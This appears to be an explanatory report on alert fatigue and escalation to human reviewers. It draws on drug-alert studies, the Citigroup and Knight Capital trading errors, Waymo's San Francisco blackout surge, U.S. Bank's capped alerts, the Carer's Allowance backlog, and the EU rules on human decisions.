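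In an older study covering more kinds of alert, Karen Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 alerts in American outpatient care from 2009 to 2011. Clinicians overrode 82,889 of them (52.6%), and reviewers judged about half of those overrides appropriate, according to HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts*. The results differed greatly by type of alert. The first two columns of figures below come from *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), and the last column is calculated from them.

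| Type of alert | Override rate | Share of overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5 |
| Patient allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 53 |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but they were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts and nearly always wrong to override the kidney alerts. A hospital that looked only at the override rate might treat the two the same way, when it probably needs to show fewer allergy alerts and make the kidney alerts more convincing.

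Ratings of overrides as "appropriate" need some caution, because another study of drug-interaction alerts from the same years judged 68.2% of overrides appropriate, compared with 12% here. Poly and colleagues found that reviewers within a study usually agreed, so the two studies probably used different criteria or had different patients.

Override rates also depend on how researchers count. Some count only the buttons that clinicians click in the alert. Others also search the patient's record for later changes, such as a lower dose ordered a few minutes after the clinician dismissed the warning. In *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019), three studies used both methods on the same alerts. In one of them, clinicians accepted 18% of alerts by the first method and 47% by the second, so the override rate was either 82% or 53%.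 The second method can overstate the alert's effect, though, since some clinicians would have made the change anyway.

### The reasons people give

In the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the most common explanations for overriding alerts were that the clinician would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Both can be good reasons. An allergy alert may be based on an old or mistaken entry in the record, and a patient who has taken two drugs together for years may be safer continuing than switching.

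The reasons prescribers give for overriding alerts don't always match what they do next. Hussain and colleagues cite a study in which records showed evidence of monitoring in only 36% of the cases where the prescriber had promised it. Some monitoring may have gone unrecorded, but "will monitor" is also a quick way to dismiss an alert.

Interviews suggest why people want to close alerts. *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care* (2025) reviewed nine studies of family doctors' views. The doctors complained that there were too many reminders, that some were inaccurate or irrelevant, and that those demanding a response interrupted their work. Short appointments left little time to deal with them. But the doctors also valued reminders as reassurance that they hadn't missed anything important, and ignoring one could leave them doubting themselves.

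### A high override rate doesn't prove alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is declining attention to alerts, including important ones, after many that were excessive or irrelevant. People often treat a high override rate as proof of it. Suppose three doctors each receive the 1,080 alerts from the first example:

| Doctor | Override rate | Dangerous orders that go ahead | Safe orders changed needlessly |
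|---|---|---|---|
| A judges every alert correctly | 91.7% | 10 | 0 |
| B overrides every false alert and half of the true ones | 95.8% | 55 | 0 |
| C tosses a coin | 50% | 55 | 495 |

In every case, ten dangerous orders go ahead because no alert appeared for them. Doctor A makes no mistakes and still overrides more than nine alerts in ten. Doctor B lets through more than five times as many dangerous orders as Doctor A, but has an override rate only four points higher. Doctor C has by far the lowest override rate and the worst results.

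Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition of alert fatigue. That review measured fatigue by the number of alerts, which is a possible cause of fatigue rather than fatigue itself. Only three of the 22 reviews reported whether overrides were appropriate.

Ray and colleagues also suggest a way to read the override rates in Nanji's study, which ranged from 24.4% for one type of alert to 85.0% for another. Clinicians were distinguishing between types, since they would probably have overridden all of them at a similar rate if they had stopped paying attention. They may have misjudged how serious drug interactions were, or the alerts may have been unclear about the danger. If so, stating the danger more clearly might help more than reducing the number of alerts, which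 could remove some that matter.

One proposed measure of alert fatigue is a significant and lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses, compared with an earlier baseline and after accounting for other causes. For example, if clinicians respond appropriately to 85% of alerts in the first three months and the rate then settles at 70%, fatigue is a plausible explanation. If the rate was 70% from the first week, the cause is probably something else.

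Nobody has validated this measure yet, and it could miss fatigue that began before the measurements did. A hospital that has used alerts for 20 years may have no baseline from before its staff grew tired of them, and newly hired doctors may already be tired of alerts from their last hospital. In both cases the rate could be low and steady despite the fatigue.

Chen, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System (CDSS) trials*, found that only about 15% of the alert trials they reviewed measured alert fatigue or asked users about it. Just six of the 106 trials in the review reported how many other decision-support tools the site already used. An alert may work well as the third a user sees that day but do nothing as the fortieth, and readers of most of these trials can't tell which it was.

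### Do alerts change what doctors prescribe?

Alerts usually improve prescribing, at least in published studies. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) reviewed 69 studies, 58 of which reported an improvement. Results were more favourable in the weaker studies, which compared periods before and after an alert began. Prescribing improved in 50 of those 56 studies, but in only eight of the 13 randomised trials. Most of the 69 studies met few of the reviewers' quality criteria.

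Alerts that steered doctors towards a preferred drug on an approved list improved prescribing in eight of nine studies, compared with five of ten for drug-interaction alerts. Clinicians in Nanji's study overrode 85.0% of the preferred-drug alerts. An alert can therefore be worth having even if people usually dismiss it, because changing 15 orders in 100 may be enough to improve prescribing.

Alerts that improve prescribing don't necessarily improve patients' health. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts modestly changed prescribing, but any reduction in harmful interactions was small enough to be due to chance. Harmful interactions are uncommon, so a real benefit would be hard to detect, but these results are still weak support for software that interrupts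 doctors many times a day.

### Interrupting the doctor or asking a pharmacist

Most alerts interrupt doctors with a pop-up they must answer before continuing. A passive alert appears on the screen but needs no response. In the 2025 review, interrupting alerts improved prescribing in eight of 12 randomised trials. All four before-and-after studies of passive alerts found an improvement, but no randomised trial used them. These results don't show that passive alerts work better, because before-and-after studies tend to give better results than randomised trials, whatever the alert design.

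Hussain and colleagues compared how often prescribers followed advice from different alert designs, using 22 studies that had searched patients' records for changes. Prescribers accepted 38.67% of the advice from interrupting pop-ups and 61.57% of the advice delivered in other ways. In four of the seven studies of alternatives, the alert went to a pharmacist, who could then contact the prescriber. Two others used fax or post, and in one the prescriber started the check.

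Pharmacists may do better because they can discard irrelevant alerts before they reach the doctor, and because doctors are used to taking their advice. A colleague's phone call may also be easier to accept than an on-screen warning. But the hospitals and alerts differed, and the pharmacists mostly handled questions about antibiotics and kidney function, so the comparison doesn't establish that sending the same alert to a pharmacist would raise acceptance by 23 points.

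It also leaves out the pharmacists' time. If 1,080 alerts go to pharmacists and each takes three minutes, that adds 54 hours of work. The next section covers what happens when there aren't enough people to do it.

### Severity levels and required reasons

Many hospitals sort alerts into tiers by severity, for example with a box the doctor must answer for the most serious and a quiet note for the least. Across all the studies Hussain and colleagues reviewed, tiers did not appear to raise acceptance, although they cite a 2009 study in which tiers increased compliance. Requiring a reason for an override did not appear to raise acceptance either, nor did adding a shortcut such as a button that lowers the dose. Few studies tested each feature and results varied widely, so some of these features may still help.

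Alert tiers are only useful if alerts are sorted into them with good judgment. If a hospital puts 60% of its alerts in the top tier, doctors will soon learn that the top-tier label is usually wrong.

Requiring a reason for each override also takes up doctors' time. In the example at the start, doctors would have to justify overriding 990 false alerts, which would take nearly three hours at ten seconds each. The answers may also be of little use, since they include "will monitor" and "other" with no explanation. A hospital could ask for a reason only when an override is dangerous enough that someone will read the answer.

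### Blocking the order

A hard stop is an alert that prevents the doctor from completing an order. In a trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a nearly hard stop for orders that combined warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Taking both raises the risk of bleeding. Doctors who ordered the combination couldn't continue without calling the pharmacy, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*.

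The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals to the hard stop or to standard practice. They counted a response as desired if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57.2% of the hard stops (111 of 194) and 13.5% of the alerts in the comparison group (20 of 148).

The university's review board ended the trial after about six months because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed, two for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. Penn Medicine reported that none of the four came to harm.

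The main measure couldn't have revealed this problem, because a doctor who gave up on a necessary drug for ten minutes counted as a success, just like one who avoided a dangerous combination. The published results also don't establish whether the hard stop did more good than harm. If the hard-stop group had responded at the comparison group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have led to the desired response, instead of 111. The roughly 85 extra changes may have prevented some bleeding, but the trial ended before anyone could weigh that benefit against the four delays.

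When a hard stop is triggered by a false alert, the patient misses treatment unless the doctor can quickly override it. Here the doctor had to phone the pharmacy, so the override was only as quick as the pharmacy's response. It would have been safer to measure from the first day how long patients waited, and to let doctors proceed immediately in an emergency.

### Showing fewer alerts

Another approach is removing the least useful alerts. A Dutch trial tested this in nine intensive care units, where staff watch patients so closely that many ordinary drug interaction warnings add little. The units switched, in random order, to software that warned only about drug combinations considered high-risk in intensive care.

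Among 9,887 patients, high-risk combinations fell by about a quarter, from 35.6 to 26.2 per 1,000 doses given. Part of this drop came from differences between units and patients. After adjusting for these, the researchers estimated the effect at 12%, with a plausible range of 5% to 18%. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* adds that patients spent less time in intensive care.

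This is probably the best evidence for any of the designs in this section, because it comes from a randomised trial that measured which drugs patients received. But only five of the nine units had interaction alerts before the trial, so the 12% combines the effect of removing poor alerts in those units with the effect of introducing good ones in the other four.

Removing alerts always risks removing a true one. Suppose a filter takes out 80% of the false alerts in the first example and four of the 90 true ones:

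| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts | 990 | 198 |
| True alerts | 90 | 86 |
| Share that are right | 8.3% | 30.3% |

If doctors acted on half of the 90 true alerts before the filter, they stopped 45 dangerous orders. With the filter, they would stop more by acting on 46 of the remaining 86, or 53%, so a small improvement in attention would make up for the four lost alerts. If they had already been acting on every true alert, the filter would save them time but let four more dangerous orders through.

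The same calculation applies whether the filter is a list written by pharmacists or a machine-learning model, but a model that learns from past overrides adds a risk. In Nanji's study, clinicians overrode 78.0% of kidney alerts, and 88% of those overrides were inappropriate. A model trained to hide the alerts clinicians usually dismiss would probably hide many that they should have followed. It should be trained on cases in which someone has checked whether the override was right.

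Hospitals can also find it hard to switch an alert off, and Hussain and colleagues mention safety concerns and pressure from patient-safety groups as reasons. If a patient is harmed after a hospital removes a warning, people can easily blame the removal, but it is hard to show that someone missed a warning because of the many useless ones before it.

### Citigroup: 711 warnings about one mistake

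Trading software has the same two kinds of alert. A trader can override a soft block but not a hard block. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader entered 58 million as the quantity instead of the value, which created 349 orders worth $444 billion.

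The trader checked the total, but a price feed had failed, so the software multiplied the quantity by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected figure. Other fields on the screen showed the real value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 lines visible. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) says that 65 were hard blocks. The trader dismissed the other 646 with one click, which the pop-up allowed without scrolling. One soft block applied to the whole basket and should have displayed its value, but because of the failed price feed it showed the value as unavailable.

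The hard blocks removed $248 billion of orders. A final dialog box showed the correct total for the rest, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" to confirm. Later controls held back most of the remaining orders, but Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the error and cancelled the order, about 15 minutes after placing it. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% in the first five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

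The drug alerts in the first example were mostly false, but these warnings came from a real error. They were hard to use because the software repeated the consequences of one mistake hundreds of times without identifying the mistake. A single warning that the basket was thousands of times larger than usual would have been much clearer. The trader might still have dismissed it, since the last box showed the total and the trader approved the basket anyway. Someone who has just dismissed 646 warnings may not read the next one carefully.

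The FCA concluded that a hard block on the value of the whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the London desk had none. The bank added a $4 billion limit there 11 days after the error.

A hard stop suits this case much better than it suited the warfarin trial. Some patients need both drugs, so blocking the combination sometimes delays proper treatment. A desk that wants to sell $58 million of shares has no legitimate reason to sell $444 billion, and a $4 billion limit would almost never delay a genuine trade.

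The alerts to other staff failed too. The orders set off 284 alerts on a monitoring screen, but the usual team was on leave and the covering team didn't escalate them. A second team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, got no reply, and followed up four hours later. The filter may have been reasonable for isolated alerts, but it hid that more than 200 had arrived together.

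An earlier incident at the same firm shows why the order of alerts matters as well as their number. In May 2018, a client wanted the firm to buy and sell the same shares at the closing price, but the exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. The monitoring tool didn't rank alerts by size or urgency or link related orders, so staff worked through them in sequence. They resubmitted part of the purchase but saw the alert about the sale only after the auction had closed. The PRA reports a loss of $2.7 million.

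### Knight Capital: 97 emails before the market opened

On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent 97 emails to a group of employees before trading began. The emails identified an error in the router, the program that sent orders to the market, early enough to prevent the damage, but the SEC found that the firm did not act on them that day. In the first 45 minutes of trading, the router sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

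Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Better wording or a severity level would have made little difference. The emails needed to reach a specific person with the authority to stop the router and a deadline for responding. If that person didn't respond in time, the software could have kept the router off when the market opened.

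A message to a group is easy to ignore because each recipient can assume someone else is dealing with it. Organisations may have many of these, such as nightly error reports that developers set up years ago. It is worth deciding which of them should be alerts and switching off the ones nobody needs.

### Which properties have good evidence?

The evidence for different alert designs varies a great deal in strength:

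| Property | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Warns only about high-risk cases | One randomised trial, in which some units had no alerts before |
| Interrupts the person | Most randomised trials found better prescribing, but none tested passive alerts |
| Blocks the action | One randomised trial found a large change in behaviour, but ended early because four patients' treatment was delayed |
| Goes to a pharmacist first | Comparisons between different hospitals |
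| Uses severity tiers | Mixed results from a small number of studies |
| Requires a reason | No clear benefit, and the reasons are often unreliable |
| Combines warnings about the same error | The Citigroup investigation |
| Has a named owner and a deadline | Reasoning from the Knight Capital case |
| Uses colour and simple layouts | Doctors' stated preferences |

The last three rest mainly on judgment, because an investigation can establish what went wrong once but not how often the same design works. They are still sensible choices because they take little effort and are unlikely to do harm. Hard stops and required reasons need more caution because they burden users each time an alert is false.

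Hospitals could answer some of these questions fairly cheaply, because the software that displays an alert can also randomly choose between two designs, and the patient's record will later show what the doctor did. Chen, Wilson and colleagues found that only 16 of 106 trials used the record system to randomise in this way at the point of care.

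## What happens when more cases are escalated than people can review?

An organisation's review capacity is the number of escalated cases its staff can properly decide in a given period. Exceptional cases tend to arrive together, so a workflow can stay within that capacity for months and then far exceed it in one afternoon.

### Why exceptions arrive together

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a day and escalates 10% of them on average. If each claim were exceptional for reasons unrelated to the others, the number of escalations would stay close to 100 and exceed 130 on only about one day in a thousand. A team that could review 130 claims a day would almost always keep up.

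Now suppose a storm brings 3,000 claims in one day, and 30% of them need a person because the cause is disputed or the amount is above the limit. The team has 900 claims to review, which is a week's work. Three such days a year would raise the daily average only from 100 to about 107, so a manager who staffed for the average would have far too few reviewers on those days.

A policy change can have the same effect. The 2023 change to veterans' burial benefits, for example, made many transport claims exceptional on the same day.

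### How a queue builds

The simplest queueing model treats a team as one server, here one that clears 100 cases an hour. Cases arrive at random, some take longer than others, and the team handles them in order. The average time from a case's arrival to its decision, in hours, is

1 / (cases the team can clear per hour − cases arriving per hour).

| Arrivals per hour | Average time to a decision | Average number of cases in the system |
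|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3 minutes | 4 |
| 90 | 6 minutes | 9 |
| 95 | 12 minutes | 19 |
| 99 | 1 hour | 99 |

Going from 80 to 95 arrivals an hour adds less than a fifth to the work but makes the average case take four times as long. Spare time keeps the queue short, even though a team that is free 20% of the time may look overstaffed.

The model unrealistically treats the team as one very fast reviewer. With ten reviewers each taking about six minutes per case, the average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review would be about 7 minutes at 80 arrivals an hour and 16 minutes at 95. The delay still grows quickly as the team approaches its limit.

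At 120 arrivals an hour, the formula no longer applies, because the queue grows by 20 cases an hour for as long as the surge lasts. After three hours, at least 60 cases are waiting, and a new case waits about 36 minutes. If arrivals then fall to 80 an hour, the backlog shrinks by 20 cases an hour and clears in about three hours. If they fall only to 95, clearing it takes 12 hours.

### Waymo: too many questions at dark traffic lights

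On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car could also ask a remote employee to confirm that it was safe to go, and then waited for an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

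Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Waymo has not said how many confirmation requests they sent, but suppose a car sends one at 5% of dark signals. If the fleet meets 20 dark signals on an ordinary day, it would send one request. At 7,000 signals it would send 350, even though the rate per signal is the same.

In a timeline for California's regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that some traffic signals were out by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for help rose far above their usual level and responses slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, the 829 cars operating in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. Some of these stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

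Even a few stopped cars can do serious harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers, who were already taking about 40% more calls than usual, phoned Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. They spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. At a city hearing described by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo said that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline.

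Some cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, points out that staff may need to move one car before freeing another, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems mostly fair, since each request was reasonable and the problem was how many there were. But the cars were designed to wait in the road for an answer.

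Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that staff can act sooner. The company can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send.

These changes deal with power cuts, but the next surge may have a different cause. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused its San Francisco service in November 2026 after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

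### U.S. Bank: limiting alerts to fit the staff

American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how U.S. Bank kept its queue short from at least 2009 until July 2014 by limiting its monitoring software to a certain number of alerts each month. The software used 22 rules to find suspicious patterns, and the bank capped alerts from the six rules that produced the most. This allowed it to manage with about 30 investigators.

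A cap on the number of alerts hides an overload. If the number of suspicious transactions doubles, investigators still receive the same number of alerts and their queue doesn't grow, but the bank misses many more suspicious transactions.

The bank had good evidence that its limits were too low. Staff checked samples of transactions that had fallen just short of producing an alert, and in the year to November 2011, an average of 50% of those they reviewed led to a report of suspicious activity. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the checks in April 2012 instead.

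Another rule prevented new alerts on any account that had produced one in the previous 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was. A limited review in 2013 found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating.

The bank later re-examined some of its old transactions and filed 2,121 late reports covering more than $700 million. The suppressed alerts accounted for 1,528 of these and more than $318 million. The rest came from other failures, such as not monitoring money transfers by people who weren't customers. Each search covered only part of the period, so the bank probably missed many more.

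FinCEN penalized the bank $185 million, part of which the bank could satisfy through a separate $528 million settlement with prosecutors. In 2020, FinCEN also penalized the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000. By comparison, doubling the team for five years would have cost $15 million if each of the 30 extra investigators cost $100,000 a year.

### Carer's Allowance: alerts that nobody examined

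In Britain, people who spend at least 35 hours a week caring for someone with a disability can claim Carer's Allowance. In 2024-25 it paid £81.90 a week to carers who earned no more than £151 a week after deductions. A carer who earned £1 too much lost the whole payment, so anyone who went over the limit without realising could quickly build up a large debt.

The tax authority sends the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) an alert when a carer's pay appears to exceed the limit. The alert doesn't prove an overpayment, because the carer may have expenses that bring the income back under the limit. An employee therefore has to check.

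The National Audit Office's *Carer's Allowance* (2024) reports that 107,500 cases were ready for investigation in 2022-23, after the department had set aside lower-priority alerts and grouped the rest by claimant. Staff investigated 50,000 (47%), and a quarter of those investigations detected or prevented an overpayment. The software deleted any case that nobody had investigated within 187 days. At the 2024-25 rate, a carer who was over the earnings limit throughout would owe nearly £2,200 by the time the case was deleted, and the overpayments could continue.

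The shortage was worse in earlier years. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into overpayments of Carer's Allowance*, published in 2019, found that between 2016 and 2018 staff followed up only 12% of the flagged cases worth investigating. With enough staff, the department would have stopped the overpayments earlier for about two-thirds of carers who owed more than £2,500 because of undeclared earnings.

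Government auditors found that the Department for Work and Pensions set its staffing to meet a savings target, and that it could meet the target by investigating about half of the alerts. Sir Peter Schofield, the department's most senior official, told MPs in January that it was "only funded for 50%, and we were doing 50%" (Work and Pensions Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

More investigations would probably have paid for themselves. Those in 2022-23 cost about £43 each, so checking the remaining cases at the same rate would have cost roughly £2.5 million. The department estimated that its investigations saved £33 million that year. The remaining cases might have saved less on average, but the extra checks would have lost money only if savings per case had been more than 90% lower.

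The target also left out the harm to carers. Liz Sayce, who led an independent review of the overpayments, told MPs in March that some people's debts "just rose and rose" without their knowledge. In the Work and Pensions Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), she accepted that checking half the alerts could make sense as a way to recover public money, but called that a very narrow perspective.

Carers' total debt rose from £150.2 million in 2018-19 to £252.7 million in 2021-22, then levelled off. The average new overpayment fell from £1,471 in 2019-20 to £988 in 2023-24, which suggests that the department was finding overpayments earlier. Better detection may also explain some of the increase in recorded debt. Leaving alerts unexamined did harm mainly because individual debts kept growing for months after the department had the information to stop them.

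The government accepted most of Sayce's recommendations. It has hired more staff to process the alerts and is developing automation that links directly to tax data, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Government to accept key recommendations of Sayce review on Carer's Allowance*. A minister said in an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2025) that funding for 27% more resources helped clear the stock of alerts. The rise in the earnings limit to £196 in April 2025 probably helped too, because fewer carers would exceed it.

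However, adding reviewers doesn't help when the rule they follow is wrong. The department's guidance on averaging irregular earnings was also wrong for ten years, so investigators who followed it could reach the wrong answer. UK Parliament's *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review* (2026) says that the department expects to reassess more than 200,000 cases and may reduce, cancel or refund the debts of around 25,000 carers.

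### Five remedies and their costs

An organisation with too many escalated cases has several options, and each gives something up:

| Remedy | What it sacrifices |
|---|---|
| Bring in extra staff | Money, and the work those people would otherwise do |
| Review the most harmful and urgent cases first | Prompt decisions on lesser cases |
| Slow the intake of new cases | Service to people who need it now |
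| Escalate fewer cases | Some exceptions that a person would have caught |
| Use a safe default while a case waits | Speed, including for cases that turn out to be routine |

**Extra staff** are the most direct remedy. In the queue example, a team that could clear 140 cases an hour would keep the average time at 3 minutes even with 120 arrivals, but a permanent team of that size would be idle for 43% of an ordinary hour. Borrowing staff costs less, provided they already have the training and access they need, but it creates a shortage elsewhere. During the pandemic, DWP moved people to new claims for another benefit, and the average number administering Carer's Allowance fell from 627 to 514.

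Temporary staff can clear a backlog caused by a brief surge in cases, such as after a storm. If an organisation regularly receives more cases each week than its permanent staff can review, the backlog will return when the temporary staff leave.

**Setting priorities** makes better use of the staff available. A good ranking accounts for both the benefit of reviewing each case and its deadline. Suppose a reviewer needs an hour for each of two cases. Reviewing the first would prevent an expected loss of $110 and can wait until tomorrow. Reviewing the second would prevent an expected loss of $40, but only if the review starts now. Taking the second case first saves $150 in total, while taking the first case first saves only $110.

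It also helps to remove cases that need no decision. DWP had a backlog of about 850,000 paper alerts about carers' national insurance records, and cut it to about 87,000 by removing the alerts that made no difference to claimants.

Low-priority cases may wait forever if urgent ones keep arriving, so every case needs a maximum waiting time. Some cases also become more serious as they wait. For example, a carer who owes £82 this week may be ranked below one who owes £2,000, but reviewing the smaller case now could prevent most of the debt that would otherwise build up.

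**Slowing intake** gives staff time to catch up. If no new cases arrived after the three-hour surge in the queue example, the team would clear the 60 waiting cases in 36 minutes instead of three hours. Waymo was able to slow intake by suspending rides, but people then lost a way to travel during an emergency. An insurer can't control when storm claims arrive, and a benefits office shouldn't turn away applicants because it is busy.

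Slowing intake can also take time to work, because cases already in progress may still need help. San Francisco received the most reports about driverless cars between 6 pm and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service. An alarm based on the number of new requests can give earlier warning than one based on long waits. In the queue example, 30 cases would arrive in the first 15 minutes of the surge instead of the usual 20, but the wait would not reach ten minutes until about 50 minutes after the surge began.

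Escalating fewer cases can be sensible or dangerous, depending on how the organisation chooses which ones to drop. Waymo reduced its requests by giving its cars information about the regional power outage. U.S. Bank limited its alerts to match the size of its team, regardless of whether the transactions were suspicious.

When many cases share a cause, one person may be able to answer the shared question for all of them. Suppose 300 customers claim for spoiled food after a storm, and an employee spends four minutes per claim confirming the power cut. Confirming it once for the whole area would save almost 20 hours, but a mistake would affect all 300 claims. A person would also still need to review any claim that raises a separate question, like the one with the refrigerator invoice.

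### What should happen while a case waits?

**A safe default** is the action the system takes until a person decides. Whether doing nothing is safe depends on the task. A payment can usually wait in the bank, but a car that waits in a traffic lane may block an ambulance. Pulling over and parking is safer if the car can do it without help, and Waymo eventually directed its fleet to do so.

Benefit cases awaiting review are harder, because continuing to pay may create a debt and stopping may leave a carer without money for food. Telling the carer about the possible overpayment immediately is a partial solution. From July to September 2024, DWP tested text messages to carers whose pay appeared to exceed the limit. It sent more than 3,500 messages, received replies from nearly 2,000 people and identified about 2,500 overpayments. A message lets the carer report a change in earnings or set money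 aside before an investigator is free.

The default also needs a time limit and a next step, such as contacting a second reviewer and then a duty manager. Backup reviewers who rely on the same phone line as the first reviewer, or work in the same building during a power cut, may be unavailable at the same time.

### Why silence must not count as approval

Some workflows might approve a request automatically if nobody answers in time. This could be reasonable for a $5 refund, since a mistake costs little and someone can check a sample later. Automatic approval is unsafe when a mistake would cause irreversible harm, because the reviewers may just be busy, and their silence is no evidence that the action is right.

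Suppose software estimates a 97% chance that a $20,000 transfer is correct, and escalates it to a person because that is too low. The bank can't recall the transfer once it is sent, so the expected loss from going ahead is 3% of $20,000, or $600. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the expected loss is still $600, because the chance that the transfer is correct hasn't changed.

Automatic approval also lets the most cases through unreviewed when reviewers are busiest. With 120 such transfers arriving each hour for three hours, the wait reaches ten minutes after about 50 minutes. From then on, about 20 transfers an hour would go through without review, for a total of about 43 by the end of the surge. At a 3% error rate, at least one of them would probably be wrong. Every transfer could still be recorded as escalated. A fraudster could cause such a surge by submitting hundreds of odd but harmless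 requests, and hide a theft among them.

A case that nobody reviews can be treated as approved even when no rule approves it. When DWP's software deleted an unexamined case after 187 days, the payments could continue as if someone had checked them. A workflow should therefore record "nobody reviewed this" separately from "a person approved this", and keep the unreviewed case open.

Sometimes acting and waiting could both do irreversible harm, as when a patient needs a drug that may be dangerous. The workflow then can't safely treat a reviewer's silence as approval or refusal. The organisation has to guarantee that someone can answer in time, and if it can't, it should stop sending such cases through the automated workflow before the queue fills up.

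## When must a person decide, and how can one tell that the person did?

An organisation that escalates only uncertain cases can still break the law, because several laws reserve certain decisions for people, or give people a right to human review, whatever the software's confidence score. The organisation also has to know whether its reviewers really decide cases or only sign them off, for example by approving a screen of claims without opening them.

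### What the law reserves for people

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as the refusal of an online loan would. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on the contract or on consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

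In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a bank to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each refusal. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scored how likely people were to repay, and a lender that had turned down a loan applicant. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Similar reasoning might apply within one organisation if staff nearly always follow a language model's recommendation.

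The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the campaign group EDRi found that EU governments seemed to have dropped the plan to restructure the article. A later draft from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents those governments, kept a narrower change to the contract exception. Under that change, a bank could treat an automated loan decision as necessary for the contract even if an employee could have made it.

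EU member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations on the final text can't begin until the European Parliament settles its position. In mid-November, the German news site netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus* still described the GDPR changes as planned, so the original Article 22 still applies.

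The EU AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including assessing creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. A claim for spoiled food isn't on the list. A person must be able to oversee high-risk systems, which includes understanding their limits, noticing anomalies, disregarding their output and stopping them. The organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary training and authority. The overseer usually doesn't have to decide each case, though.

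Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists human oversight among the duties that the EU has postponed. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities as the reasons compliance was harder than expected. The regulation took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

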